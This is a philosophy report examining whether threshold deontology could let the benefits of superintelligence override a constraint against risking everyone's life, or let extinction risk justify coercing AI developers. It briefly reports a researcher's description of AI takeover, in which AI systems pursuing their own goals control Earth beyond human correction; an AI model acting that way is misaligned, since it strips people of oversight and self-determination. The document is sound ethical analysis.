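# Threshold Deontology and the Risk of Human Extinction from AI: Can Great Benefits Override a Moral Constraint?

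## Moral constraints and the choice about advanced AI

Threshold deontology is the moral view that acts such as killing, torturing or deceiving innocent people are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless enough is at stake. The view bears on a choice that AI companies and governments now face, because advanced AI might greatly lengthen and improve human lives and might also end all of them. One question is whether the benefits could be large enough to permit exposing everyone to that risk. Another is whether the danger could be grave enough to permit treating people in ways that would otherwise be wrong, in order to stop it.

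Both questions rest on the idea of a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word narrowly, for a moral restriction that can require a person not to bring about the most good and that does not come from a special tie such as friendship or parenthood. "Do not kill the innocent" is a constraint in this sense if it still holds when killing one person would save several. Deontology is the family of moral theories that include restrictions and duties of this sort.

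### The surgeon and the trolley

Philosophers usually explain constraints with a pair of cases. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. The tram will kill five workmen if it takes one track and one workman if it takes the other. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one workman.

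Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, compares the trolley driver with a transplant surgeon who could save five dying patients with the organs of one healthy young man. The surgeon asks the man to give up his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked about the two cases said that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not take the organs anyway. In both cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five live who would otherwise have died, so something other than the number of deaths must explain the difference.

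Foot's explanation was the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. People have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and the negative duty is stricter. Foot observed that most people in rich countries let strangers abroad starve, and that there is surely something wrong with this, but it is not the same as sending them poisoned food. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way the tram goes, so the driver should injure as few people as possible. The surgeon, however, is choosing between injuring one person and failing to help five.

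The distinction between doing and allowing works well for the driver but less well for a bystander. Thomson imagined a bystander who could divert the trolley by throwing a switch. Throwing the switch would kill one person, whereas doing nothing would only let five die. Thomson thought the bystander may still throw it. If so, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and the distinction is not enough to explain which choices are permissible.

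Thomson also considered a version of the surgeon's case in which the five patients are dying because the surgeon, through carelessness or even greed, gave them a harmful drug. Without the operation, the surgeon will have killed five people instead of one. Thomson still thought the operation plainly wrong. So the constraint against killing forbids the surgeon to kill the young man even when doing so would reduce the number of people the surgeon kills.

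Another explanation appeals to the harm's role in the agent's plan. According to the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, a person may sometimes cause as a foreseen side effect a harm that it would be wrong to aim at, whether as an end or as a means. Foot pointed out that if the man on the side track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump down and brain him with a crowbar, because his death was never part of the plan. The surgeon, by contrast, needs the young man's body. Thomson turned this into a rough test of whether the five would still live if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The five on the trolley line would still live, but the surgeon's five patients would not.

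The test is only rough. Thomson described a version in which the side track loops back, so that the trolley would reach the five from behind if the one man's body did not stop it. The agent needs the man to be there in this version, but Thomson thought that an extra stretch of track could hardly make turning the trolley wrong. Calling a death a side effect does not excuse it, either. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They did not want anyone to die, but they were still murderers, because earning a living is not nearly a good enough reason for causing deaths they foresaw.

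Building a dangerous AI system only partly resembles either case. It would count as doing harm rather than allowing it, because the developers would be creating the danger. But no developer needs anybody to die, so the deaths would be a side effect, as in the trolley case. The trolley driver, however, redirects a threat that already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that, on the usual view, it would be wrong to set a trolley moving towards one person to save five. AI developers look more like people who start a new trolley, except that the people on the track are also among those the project is meant to benefit.

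### Consequentialism, absolutism and threshold deontology

Consequentialists judge acts only by their consequences, so the right act is the one that produces the most good. If killing the healthy patient would save four lives on balance and have no other effects, the surgeon ought to kill. Many consequentialists soften this in practice, arguing that killing an innocent person very seldom has the best results, so people will do better overall if they treat it as unthinkable. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, call this the conformist strategy and point out that it doesn't change the underlying standard, under which a surgeon with perfect knowledge and perfect motives should still kill the patient. For a consequentialist, there is no constraint on building AI that would need overriding. The only question is whether building it has better expected consequences than the alternatives, and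 consequentialists can disagree sharply about that, especially over whether to count people who do not yet exist.

Absolutists hold that at least some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden intentionally killing an innocent person, even to prevent the intentional killing of two others, and Immanuel Kant argued against lying even to prevent a murder. The standard objection is a case in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures one innocent person. An absolutist has to say that the torture is still wrong, and many people take that as proof that absolutism is false. Some philosophers have tried to weaken the objection by denying that deaths add up. John Taurek argued that each victim suffers only his or her own death, so nobody suffers a loss a million times as great. Most deontologists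 think this goes too far. Absolutism also might not rule out much in the case of AI, because the Catholic prohibition covers intentional killing, and human extinction through an AI accident would not be intentional.

Threshold deontologists take a position between these two. They hold that a surgeon may not kill one person to save five, and an interrogator may not torture one innocent person to save two, but that torture becomes permissible at some level of disaster, perhaps a thousand lives and perhaps far more. Some set the same threshold for every constraint, and others set it higher for graver wrongs. The view is attractive because it matches what most people think about both the surgeon and the bomb, but its defenders have to say where the threshold lies and why. McNaughton and Rawling describe constraints as open to override especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe,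 and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they lapse when the consequences of compliance become dire. These usual descriptions cover preventing terrible outcomes but don't mention gaining great benefits.

### What developers want, and what they may cause

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within a decade, according to the open letter described in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In OpenAI's published plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI with the electrification of rural America and hope for faster science and growth, and a personal AI for everyone on Earth.

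In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and notes that 170,000 people now die every day. He compares AI development to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. On that view, even a high chance of disaster can be worth accepting. His calculation considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he added in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong that this is not necessarily the standpoint to adopt all things considered.

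Some of the same companies warn of catastrophe. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, complaining that the leading laboratories are "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, 2026, *How do you price the end of the world?*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make the technology possible, said in a November speech that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

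Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke at the same event. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and that no human could stop them. In the lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, and added that even survivors would have lost their self-determination. An estimate of takeover is therefore not an estimate of extinction, and a moral argument about the risk of death should not substitute one for the other.

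Some people who take the danger seriously want to stop work on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced a statement, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calling for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". The signatories, who numbered almost 65,000 according to a later institute newsletter, include eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

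### The override argument

A defender of building superintelligence could simply deny that there is any constraint in the way. A more interesting defence grants the constraint and claims that the benefits override it:

1. Building superintelligence imposes a risk of death on everyone alive, and a moral constraint forbids imposing such a risk.
2. Constraints yield when enough is at stake.
3. The expected benefits of superintelligence are of the right kind, and of sufficient size, to make a constraint yield.
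4. Nobody can secure those benefits in an acceptable and safer way.
5. So building superintelligence is permissible.

Premise 1 is a concession to the critics. If it is false, the defender's job is easier, because the benefits only have to outweigh the risks, not also meet a threshold. The defender does, however, need the other premises. An absolutist about the relevant constraint will reject premise 2 and hold that no amount of benefit can override the constraint.

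Premise 3 contains two claims, one about the size of the benefit and one about its kind, and the first could be true without the second. Few deontologists, if any, think that the surgeon could kill the young man to give a billion people a mild pleasure. The wording about catastrophe therefore matters. If only preventing disaster can override a constraint, then a richer and more interesting future probably does not qualify, however rich it is. Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps the defender here, since it presents ageing as a fatal illness that everyone already has, and longer life as rescue from it. Whether death in old age is a catastrophe in the relevant sense is one of the main points in dispute.

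As for premise 4, even people who favour building superintelligence doubt that it has to happen at full speed. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development "when needed". In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to move quickly until the system is within reach and then pause briefly before full deployment. Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which might take six to twelve months. If a slower route would secure most of the same benefits at a lower risk, the defender can't count the whole value of superintelligence in favour of the faster route, only what speed would add, chiefly the lives of people who would otherwise die while waiting. That is still a large number (about 62 million in a year, at 170,000 deaths a day), but delay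 would also lower the risk that saving those lives has to justify.

This report first examines premise 2, in "How a threshold on a moral constraint works" and "Whether any threshold is arbitrary or unstable". "Whether risking everyone's life breaks a constraint" covers premise 1. "Which benefits can count towards a threshold" covers the kind of benefit that premise 3 requires, while "How probabilities enter the threshold test" and "Projected AI benefits measured against possible thresholds" cover its size. The section on projected benefits also covers premise 4, because the gain from building now depends on what would be lost by waiting.

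### The reverse argument

The idea that constraints yield can also support the case against building superintelligence. A threshold deontologist who would permit torture to stop a bomb from killing a million people can hardly deny that eight billion deaths would reach the threshold. So if building superintelligence threatens human extinction, it may be permissible to break other constraints to prevent it, such as those against coercion, deception and seizing property. As with the override argument, this holds only if there is no acceptable milder way to avert the disaster.

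The reverse argument has a clear advantage because it appeals to the prevention of disaster, which is the case threshold deontologists had in mind all along. It therefore does not have to show that a benefit is of the right kind. But it does need a threshold. Even if AI companies are breaking a constraint and ought to be stopped, their wrongdoing would not by itself release anyone else from the duty not to harm them. As McNaughton and Rawling explain, a constraint gives each person a reason not to kill, and that reason holds even when killing one person is the only way to prevent someone else from killing two.

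How far the argument applies depends on what its supporters want to do. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Enforcing such a ban would involve large-scale coercion, but states already coerce people who handle dangerous materials, and few people would say that only a looming catastrophe could justify this. Sabotage or violence by private individuals would need a much stronger justification than a law does.

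Foot saw a danger in this type of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. If it were always right to do a smaller harm to prevent a large enough one, a murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two. A high threshold reduces this danger but does not remove it, because people who sincerely expect the end of the world will believe that almost any threshold has been passed. "Preventing extinction as a reason to break other constraints" discusses how probable the disaster must be, and how likely the drastic act must be to prevent it, before such a belief could justify anything.

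## How a threshold on a moral constraint works

The case of the hidden nuclear device shows why deontologists adopted thresholds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, torturing one innocent person would save ten, a thousand or a million lives. A deontologist can fairly easily forbid the torture if it would save ten people, since deontologists already forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Forbidding it is much harder to accept if it would save a million.

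Torture is harder to justify here than in the ticking-bomb story familiar from arguments about terrorism, because the victim is innocent. The prisoner in that story arguably gave up some of his protection against torture by planting the bomb. An innocent person has given up none, so only the number of lives at stake can count in favour of the torture.

### From absolutism to thresholds

Kant's answer was "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as hyperbole. An absolutist who agrees with Kant can care about the million deaths and still deny that preventing them would make the torture permissible. Critics often accuse absolutists of caring more about their own moral purity than about other people's lives. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, replied that murder can compromise the murderer's moral purity only if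 there is already something wrong with murder, so a wish for purity can't be the source of the prohibition.

Nagel wrote the essay during the Vietnam War to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong even when they would work. He thought it right to keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". This condition covers how sure the agent is as well as how much is at stake, whereas thresholds are usually defined by the stakes alone. But Nagel did not think that meeting both parts of the condition makes the act permissible. He wrote that "It does not become all right" even though the person might have no choice but to do something terrible.

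Nagel's tentative explanation was that people who treat someone horribly must be able to justify it to that person. A rescuer who leaves one passenger on a sinking ship in order to save several others can give that reason to the one left behind. A torturer who told a prisoner why it was essential to pull out his fingernails would be justifying the act to the world rather than to the prisoner. Nagel concluded that the world may put an innocent person in a "moral blind alley", where every available choice is wrong. This contradicts the principle that people can only be obliged to do what is possible for them, but he seemed willing to give it up.

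Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether these constraints are absolute or may give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be inconsistent, because Nozick also made the same point as Taurek, that nobody suffers the sum of different people's harms. A threshold measured in lives requires some form of aggregation, which means adding up the harms of different people.

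*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) recounts that Michael Moore declared himself a "threshold deontologist" in his 1989 article "Torture and the Balance of Evils". Moore put the number of lives needed to justify torture very high. He was writing about interrogators in Israel's General Security Service, and he thought that almost none of their real decisions, and perhaps none at all, would reach that number. He held that, below the threshold, the ban on torturing the innocent is as strict as any absolutist's.

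Moore's version agrees with absolutism in nearly every real case but still permits torture that would save a million people. Its drawback is that a very high threshold also forbids torture in cases that fall just short of it, where a great many people will die.

Deontologists have also given other replies to cases where obeying a moral norm would allow a disaster. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking the norm. Bernard Williams thought that such cases lie beyond morality, and that people in them just do what they have to do. Others say that someone who tortures to avert a disaster acts wrongly but deserves praise for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards all of these as evasions and counts absolutism and thresholds as the only plausible replies.

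Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, bases the threshold on respect for persons, which is also how many deontologists explain constraints. This gives deontologists a reason to adopt a threshold beyond escaping an embarrassing example. In Johnson's main case, Janik discovers a bomb that will kill 10,001 people. He can stop it only by reaching a detonator that someone has hidden inside a bystander, and removing the detonator will kill the bystander. Respect for the bystander counts against killing him, but the 10,001 deserve respect too. Johnson argues that Janik isn't really taking them into account if no number of them could change what he ought to do.

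An absolutist can answer that Janik may think hard about the 10,001, grieve for them and still conclude that he may not kill. Johnson thinks deliberation is somewhat insincere if it could never have led to a different conclusion. Even if that is right, it shows only that some threshold exists. Johnson adds that the threshold must be well above two or three lives, because doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, but this still leaves an enormous range of possible thresholds.

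### Fixed and sliding-scale thresholds

A fixed threshold is one level of bad consequences at which every constraint stops applying. A sliding-scale threshold rises with how serious the wrong is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

A fixed threshold has strange results wherever it is set. If it is set at a thousand lives, lying to save nine hundred people is as firmly forbidden as torturing someone to save them. If it is low enough to allow the lie, it also allows the torture. A sliding scale avoids both results. It also fits the philosopher Samantha Brennan's observation that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing them.

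But a sliding scale requires a ranking of wrongs, and some philosophers deny that acts which are wrong in themselves can be more or less wrong. The practice of punishment suggests that they can, since courts punish some wrongs more heavily than others, and the best explanation seems to be that some breaches of duty are graver. The ranking must also be based on the wrongs themselves. If killing counted as graver than lying only because it takes worse consequences to justify killing, the ranking could not explain why the threshold for killing is higher.

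### Threshold functions

Two legal scholars, Zamir and Medina (2010), developed the most precise version of the idea because they wanted to add moral constraints to the cost-benefit analysis that governments use. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, they proposed using mathematical threshold functions to decide whether an act that breaks a constraint is permissible. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, sets out the main forms of these functions. B is the benefit of the act, C is the harm it does, and T is the value of the function. The act is permissible when T is positive.

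One form adds a set amount, A, to the harm:

T = B − (C + A)

Another applies a multiplier, k, to the harm:

T = B − k·C

A third does both:

T = B − k·C − A

With k = 1 and A = 0, the third formula is simple consequentialism, since any net benefit is enough. A very large k or A gives something close to absolutism, and values in between give threshold deontology.

Suppose we count only deaths caused and deaths prevented. Janik would kill one person and save 10,001, so C = 1 and B = 10,001. With an added amount of 999, T = 10,001 − (1 + 999) = 9,001. With a multiplier of 1,000, T = 10,001 − 1,000 = 9,001. With a multiplier of 500 and an added amount of 500, T = 10,001 − 500 − 500 = 9,001. Janik may act under all three versions of the threshold. The surgeon who would kill one patient to save five may not, because T = 5 − 1,000 = −995 in each case.

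These numbers are only illustrations, chosen so that the three forms agree about killing one person. They come apart as the number of victims grows:

| People killed | Added amount (A = 999) | Multiplier (k = 1,000) | Both (k = 500, A = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 saved | more than 1,000 saved | more than 1,000 saved |
| 10 | more than 1,009 saved | more than 10,000 saved | more than 5,500 saved |
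| 10 million | more than 10,000,999 saved | more than 10 billion saved | more than about 5 billion saved |

The added amount matters less as the harm grows. An act that kills ten million people needs to save barely more than ten million, which is almost what a consequentialist would require. A multiplier instead requires too much when the harm is large. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, imagines an atomic bomb that would kill ten million innocent people and save the whole human race, then seven billion people. Someone who thinks that killing ten people requires saving ten thousand might accept a ratio of 1,000 to one. But the bomb's ratio is only about 700 to one, so a pure multiplier would forbid using it, even though the human race would then die out. More generally, a multiplier of 1,000 rules out any act that kills more than a thousandth of the people alive,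 however many it would save.

Wonnell's conclusion that no linear formula can capture these judgements goes a little too far. A formula with a multiplier of 500 and an added amount of 5,000 would justify killing ten people only if that saved more than 10,000 lives, and it would also allow the atomic bomb. However, it would require saving more than 5,500 lives to justify killing one person, so anyone who put that figure at 1,000 would have to revise it. The combined formula can therefore fit more of people's judgements than either simple form, but perhaps not all of them at once.

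Tippit also mentions a logarithmic form, T = ln(B − C) − K, for cases in which the constraint and the net benefit belong on different scales. Because ln(B − C) exceeds K exactly when B − C exceeds e^K, this form permits the same acts as a rule that benefits must exceed costs by a fixed amount, e^K.

The added amount behaves much like a fixed threshold, and the multiplier is a simple sliding scale, because the benefit required rises with the harm. But how wrong an act is depends on more than the harm it does. A lie and a broken promise might do equal damage without being equally wrong. A full sliding scale would therefore need different values of k or A for different constraints, and its user would have to choose many numbers. Wonnell also worries that people who follow a moral rule don't usually feel that they are doing a calculation. A threshold deontologist can reply that the formula describes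 when an act is permissible, not how to make decisions, but this makes it less useful to the officials for whom Zamir and Medina designed it.

### Whether the act becomes permitted or required

Alexander writes that past the threshold, a person is "permitted, and perhaps required" to do what morality otherwise prohibits. If killing the bystander is only permitted, Janik does nothing wrong by refusing, but if it is required, his refusal is itself a serious wrong. Johnson makes the stronger claim that Janik has a duty to kill.

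The stronger claim follows if consequentialism applies once the threshold is passed, because on most consequentialist views the best available act is a duty. Killing one person would then be forbidden if it saved 1,000 people but compulsory if it saved 1,001. A deontologist who finds that jump implausible could set one threshold for permission and a higher one for duty. Between the two, Janik could choose whether to act. Zamir and Medina's functions do not settle the matter, because a positive T establishes only that the act is permissible.

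The override argument needs only a permission, because it concludes only that building superintelligence is permissible. Someone who used the reverse argument to derive a duty would be making the much stronger claim that people who decline to coerce or deceive AI developers are doing wrong.

### What remains owed to the victims

Johnson holds that the constraint still applies above the threshold because, if it disappeared there, killing the bystander would become like any other useful act. Johnson quotes Alexander's objection that this treats people whose deaths could save others as "expendable resources". To explain how the constraint still applies, Johnson uses Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means infringing it impermissibly. An absolutist thinks every infringement is a violation, while a threshold deontologist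 thinks some infringements are permissible.

Johnson supports this by comparing Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Both save a net 10,000 lives, and Johnson supposes that both are required to act. People will admire Claudia if she gives the money gladly and without hesitation, but they will be alarmed if Janik kills the bystander that way. Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt, shame, pride and anguish that suits someone who had to harm another person deliberately. It differs from the regret of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, because Janik chose to kill, and from ordinary remorse, because Janik should not have acted otherwise.

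Feelings are weak evidence that a constraint has survived. Johnson mentions parents who feel a similar pang when they punish a child for the child's own good, and suggests that they too are infringing a small constraint. That may be right, but decent people may simply dislike hurting anyone, even when doing so isn't wrong. Compensation is a better test, and Johnson says reparations are often appropriate in these cases. If Janik owes the bystander's family something he doesn't owe other bereaved families, the most likely explanation is that the bystander had a claim against him that the 10,001 lives did not cancel.

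Johnson thinks Janik does nothing wrong, while Nagel denied that a person in Janik's position could claim any justification. De Wijze describes such agents as doing wrong in order to do right, and Johnson considers their disagreement mostly verbal.

Philosophers also disagree about whether benefits outweigh the constraint when the threshold is reached. Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, argues that constraints hold independently of consequences, and that consequences start to matter only in certain extreme cases. He objects that if a constraint were just one heavy reason among others, it would be unclear why only a catastrophe could outweigh it. His account explains why small benefits don't weaken a constraint, but not why consequences start to matter when they do.

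If infringing a constraint creates a duty to compensate the people wronged, that duty could not be fulfilled after extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. AI developers who relied on the override argument would therefore have to provide in advance whatever they owed to the people they put at risk.

### Choosing between acts above the threshold

Suppose a bomb threatens 5,000 people, and Janik can either kill one bystander to save 4,000 of them or kill three bystanders to save 4,010. Both options pass all three versions of the test above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threshold deontologists have not settled how to reason from this point.

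If Janik simply counts lives, he should kill three people, because that saves a net 4,007 lives, compared with 3,999 for killing one. He could instead use an agent-weighted total, in which deaths he causes count for more than deaths he fails to prevent. If each killing counts as a hundred deaths, killing one person scores 3,900 and killing three scores 3,710, so he should kill one. He could also apply the threshold again to the two additional killings, which would save only ten more people, far below any threshold a deontologist would accept.

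Plain totals look like the worst of these methods, because killing two extra people for the sake of ten seems to be just what the constraint was meant to prevent. Yet the usual procedure for threshold functions includes something like them. As Tippit describes it, the function determines only which acts are permissible, and an ordinary cost-benefit calculation then determines how much of the permissible act is best. Zamir and Medina allow exceptions, in which one permissible act takes priority over another with a larger net benefit.

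The choice of method also matters for AI. If the benefits of superintelligence were large enough to justify some risk to everyone, a developer who considered only the totals could accept further risk for a modest gain, for instance by skipping a month of safety testing. Having to justify each additional risk separately would rule this out.

### Whether the threshold can differ between people

Threshold deontologists usually assume that when a threshold is reached, it is reached for everyone. Löschke argues that friendship can affect whether it is reached for a particular person. His example comes from the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Carl, a nightclub cook, is holding a fork when a kitchen hand lunges at him, and Carl accidentally kills the man. Carl begs his friend Dave not to call the police. Dave helps him hide the body in someone else's coffin, and the two later lie to the man's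 widow and son. Löschke thinks that Dave's actions would be wrong for a stranger but may be permissible, or even required, for Dave.

His explanation starts from the claim that it is unjust for a basically good person to suffer badly. Dave has experienced Carl's good qualities over the years, so he can reasonably judge that prison would be an undeserved disaster for Carl and that the threshold has been reached, whereas a stranger who knows only about the killing cannot. The account does not permit every favour to a friend or relative. For example, a politician who gives his unqualified children lucrative government jobs can't reasonably regard the alternative as a catastrophe.

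Löschke uses "catastrophe" as a technical term for any outcome bad enough to make infringing the constraint permissible, which may be far less bad than mass death. He admits that calling an outcome a catastrophe in this sense cannot justify the act, because it only means that the act is justified. It is also unclear whether the threshold really differs between Dave and the stranger. If friendship matters because of what friends know about each other, the two could face the same threshold but have different evidence about whether Carl's case reaches it. Löschke replies that being acquainted with someone's goodness gives more certainty than hearing about it, and that a stranger could hardly ever be certain enough. This still seems to be a difference in evidence rather than in how much has to be at stake.

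On either reading, two people facing the same facts may not be equally justified in breaching a constraint. An engineer at an AI company who has seen a system behave dangerously might be justified in breaking a promise of confidentiality, even if an outsider relying on rumour would not be justified in a comparable breach.

### The necessity condition

Nearly every case in this literature includes the word "only". Janik can stop the bomb only by killing the bystander. *When Is a Side Constraint Not a Side Constraint?* (Sanchez, 2006) describes a similar case from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin held that human dignity creates a presumption against torture strong enough to rule out weighing costs and benefits case by case. He then considered a nuclear device in Manhattan. The authorities are sure that they have caught the person who planted it and that "torture, and only torture"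 will make him reveal where it is.

The word "only" expresses the necessity condition, which requires that breaking the constraint be the only acceptable way to secure the good or avert the disaster. Without this condition, a threshold would permit too much. Suppose that Janik could save all 10,001 people by calling an engineer who can jam the detonator. The threshold function still gives T = 9,001 for killing the bystander, because it compares the killing with doing nothing. Yet the killing would obviously be wrong. High stakes can justify breaking a constraint when that is necessary to avert a disaster, but they do not show that it is necessary.

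One could add the condition as a separate test, or build it into the formula by measuring B against the best acceptable alternative rather than doing nothing. If evacuating the area would save 9,500 of the 10,001 people, killing the bystander would save only 501 more, and T would fall to 501 − 1,000 = −499. An imperfect alternative can therefore make the drastic act wrong. The second method is more informative because most alternatives are partly effective.

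The alternative can itself be morally objectionable. If deceiving the bomber would find the device as reliably as torturing him, the torture isn't necessary, even though deception also breaks a constraint. A delay or a large expense can also be acceptable when the other option is to kill someone. Dworkin's example stipulates that nothing else would work, but in real cases an interrogator or a government seldom knows that.

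People can also create the necessity they later appeal to. Nagel's example of an ordinary blind alley is someone who has become engaged to two people and must now break a promise to one of them. That person is still to blame, because they should never have made both promises. Similarly, even if an AI company is right that it must move quickly because its rivals will, it is partly responsible for the lack of a safer option if it helped start the race.

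## Whether any threshold is arbitrary or unstable

Anyone who accepts premise 2 of the override argument has to say how much must be at stake before a constraint can be overridden. In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) quotes a later article in which Alexander asked whether the threshold for killing is 2, 20, 200 or 2,000 lives saved, "and why".

Alexander also doubts that deontologists are entitled to any threshold at all. As Moore (2019) describes the complaint in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. A deontologist might answer this complaint by explaining why there has to be a threshold, without saying at what number it lies.

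### Why 1,000 lives and not 999

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless someone murders an innocent person. Ellis calls murdering one person to save one "Act 1", murdering one to save two "Act 2", and so on up to Act 400. Suppose a threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. Then murder seems to become right at some act in the series. This is inconsistent with two further claims taken together, that nobody can give a reason for choosing one number over its neighbours and that the difference between right and wrong is not arbitrary.

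Ellis traces the difficulty to incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing two considerations. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, but the case for murdering someone to save the passengers depends entirely on the consequences. Ellis contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit on a deserted road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about when speeding is justified, but they know what to argue about, because speed limits exist to prevent deaths and injuries and the driver is trying to save a life. Because the deontologist's ban on murder serves no further purpose, people have no similar basis for arguing about when to override it.

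Some deontologists reply that a wise person can judge such cases without a formula. Ellis thinks this is little more than bluff, because judgement has to be based on something, and nobody has explained what a wise person would notice about Act 27 that is missing from Act 26. Another reply is that an exact threshold exists but we can't know where it is. Someone who believes that a foetus becomes a person at a definite moment can sensibly admit not knowing when, because there may be facts about personhood that we haven't grasped. But we already know everything relevant about Act 27. It would kill one person and save 27, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would show this to be just enough to justify the killing.

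The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. In the same way, murdering one person might become gradually less wrong as the number saved rises, until it is clearly right, with no exact point at which the change happens. Ellis accepts that this could be coherent. It requires cases that fall between the whole numbers, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But a vague threshold still has to be justified. There is no exact boundary between red and orange, but if we had to draw one, we would know roughly where to put it. With murder, we would have to defend even the rough location. A vague boundary somewhere between 50 and 60 lives is as hard to justify as an exact one at 57, and so is a vague boundary between 7 and 20.

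Cook tries to justify a range by appealing to common sense. Killing is wrong below a lower limit and required above an upper limit, and between the two a person may either kill or refuse. In the hijacking, the limits might be 50 and 100. Cook would find them by averaging people's considered judgements. The lower limit is where people start to feel unsure that killing is wrong, and the upper limit is where they become sure that it is right. Cook doesn't think this is arbitrary. Threshold deontology is supposed to systematise common sense, so Cook thinks common sense is the proper source for its limits.

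Ellis had already objected that agreement can't settle moral questions the way it settles how we use colour words, because people must be able to ask whether their own society's morality is right. If everyone agreed on a threshold of 50 but nobody could explain why, their agreement would be puzzling and wouldn't justify the number. Cook answers that people can revise the numbers as they reflect and argue, and doubts that there is one set of correct answers beyond what each group values.

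That answer has serious drawbacks. Cook would apply the method separately to each culture, so the same killing could be permissible in one country and wrong in another. It is also unclear whose judgements would count in the case of superintelligence, which would endanger people in every culture at once. And Cook sets aside the intuitions of absolutists and consequentialists as contrary to common sense, so the method could never show that the common-sense belief in a threshold is mistaken.

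Surveys may still provide useful evidence. Much of the research on moral dilemmas asks about killing one person to save five. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond killing one to save five*, argue that this focus may hide more nuanced commitments, which appear when researchers vary the number and ratio of lives. Such surveys could show where people's confidence changes, but not whether that confidence is justified.

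Ellis is probably right that nobody can derive a threshold, or even a narrow range, from the nature of murder and the value of lives. But as an argument against any threshold, this proves too much. If we can't tell whether the boundary lies between 7 and 20 or between 50 and 60, then we also can't know that killing one person to save one other is wrong while killing one to save eight billion is not. Ellis seems to accept this, since he grants the starting verdicts on Act 1 and Act 400 only for the sake of argument. Yet most people are much surer of the judgements about one life and eight billion than of any claim about incommensurability. They can reasonably keep both judgements while admitting that they don't know exactly where between them the threshold lies.

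### Whether deontologists are entitled to a threshold

The complaint that thresholds are ad hoc has better answers. Moore points out that deontologists already have to explain why constraints defeat the case for doing more good in everyday cases, which fall below the threshold. His explanation is that the more stringent obligation prevails. The obligation not to kill one person is more stringent than the obligation to save five, but it may be less stringent than the obligation to save a million. On this view, the same principle explains why the surgeon must not operate and why someone may torture to stop the bomb, so deontologists don't need to add a separate principle for the threshold.

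Moore recognises that this requires an independent account of stringency, just as a sliding scale requires an independent ranking of wrongs. Even a good account of stringency might leave the exact threshold uncertain.

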